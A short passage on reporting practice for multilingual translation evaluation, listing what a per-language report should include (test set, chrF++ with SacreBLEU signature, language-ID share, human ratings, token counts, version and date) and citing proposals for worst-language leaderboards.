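*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) adds that claims about a model serving two languages equally well can depend on choices that researchers don't report, such as which inputs they included. Its remedy is to publish those conditions and the rule for including inputs. For translation, a useful report would give at least the following for each language and direction:

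- the script and regional variety, the test set and the number of sentences
- the chrF++ score with its SacreBLEU signature, and another system's score on the same sentences
- the share of output in the right language
- human ratings, with the number of raters, or a statement that there are none
- the average number of tokens per sentence
- the version of the system and the date of the test

Human ratings are the most expensive part of an evaluation and the part most often missing for small languages. Bansal and colleagues left them out for most of their languages because of the cost, and expected raters to be hard to find for some.

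Choudhury and Deshpande also want researchers to state which idea of fairness they used to choose a model, and suggest extra leaderboards that rank models by their score in their worst language as well as by their average. This would take almost no extra work where per-language scores already exist.
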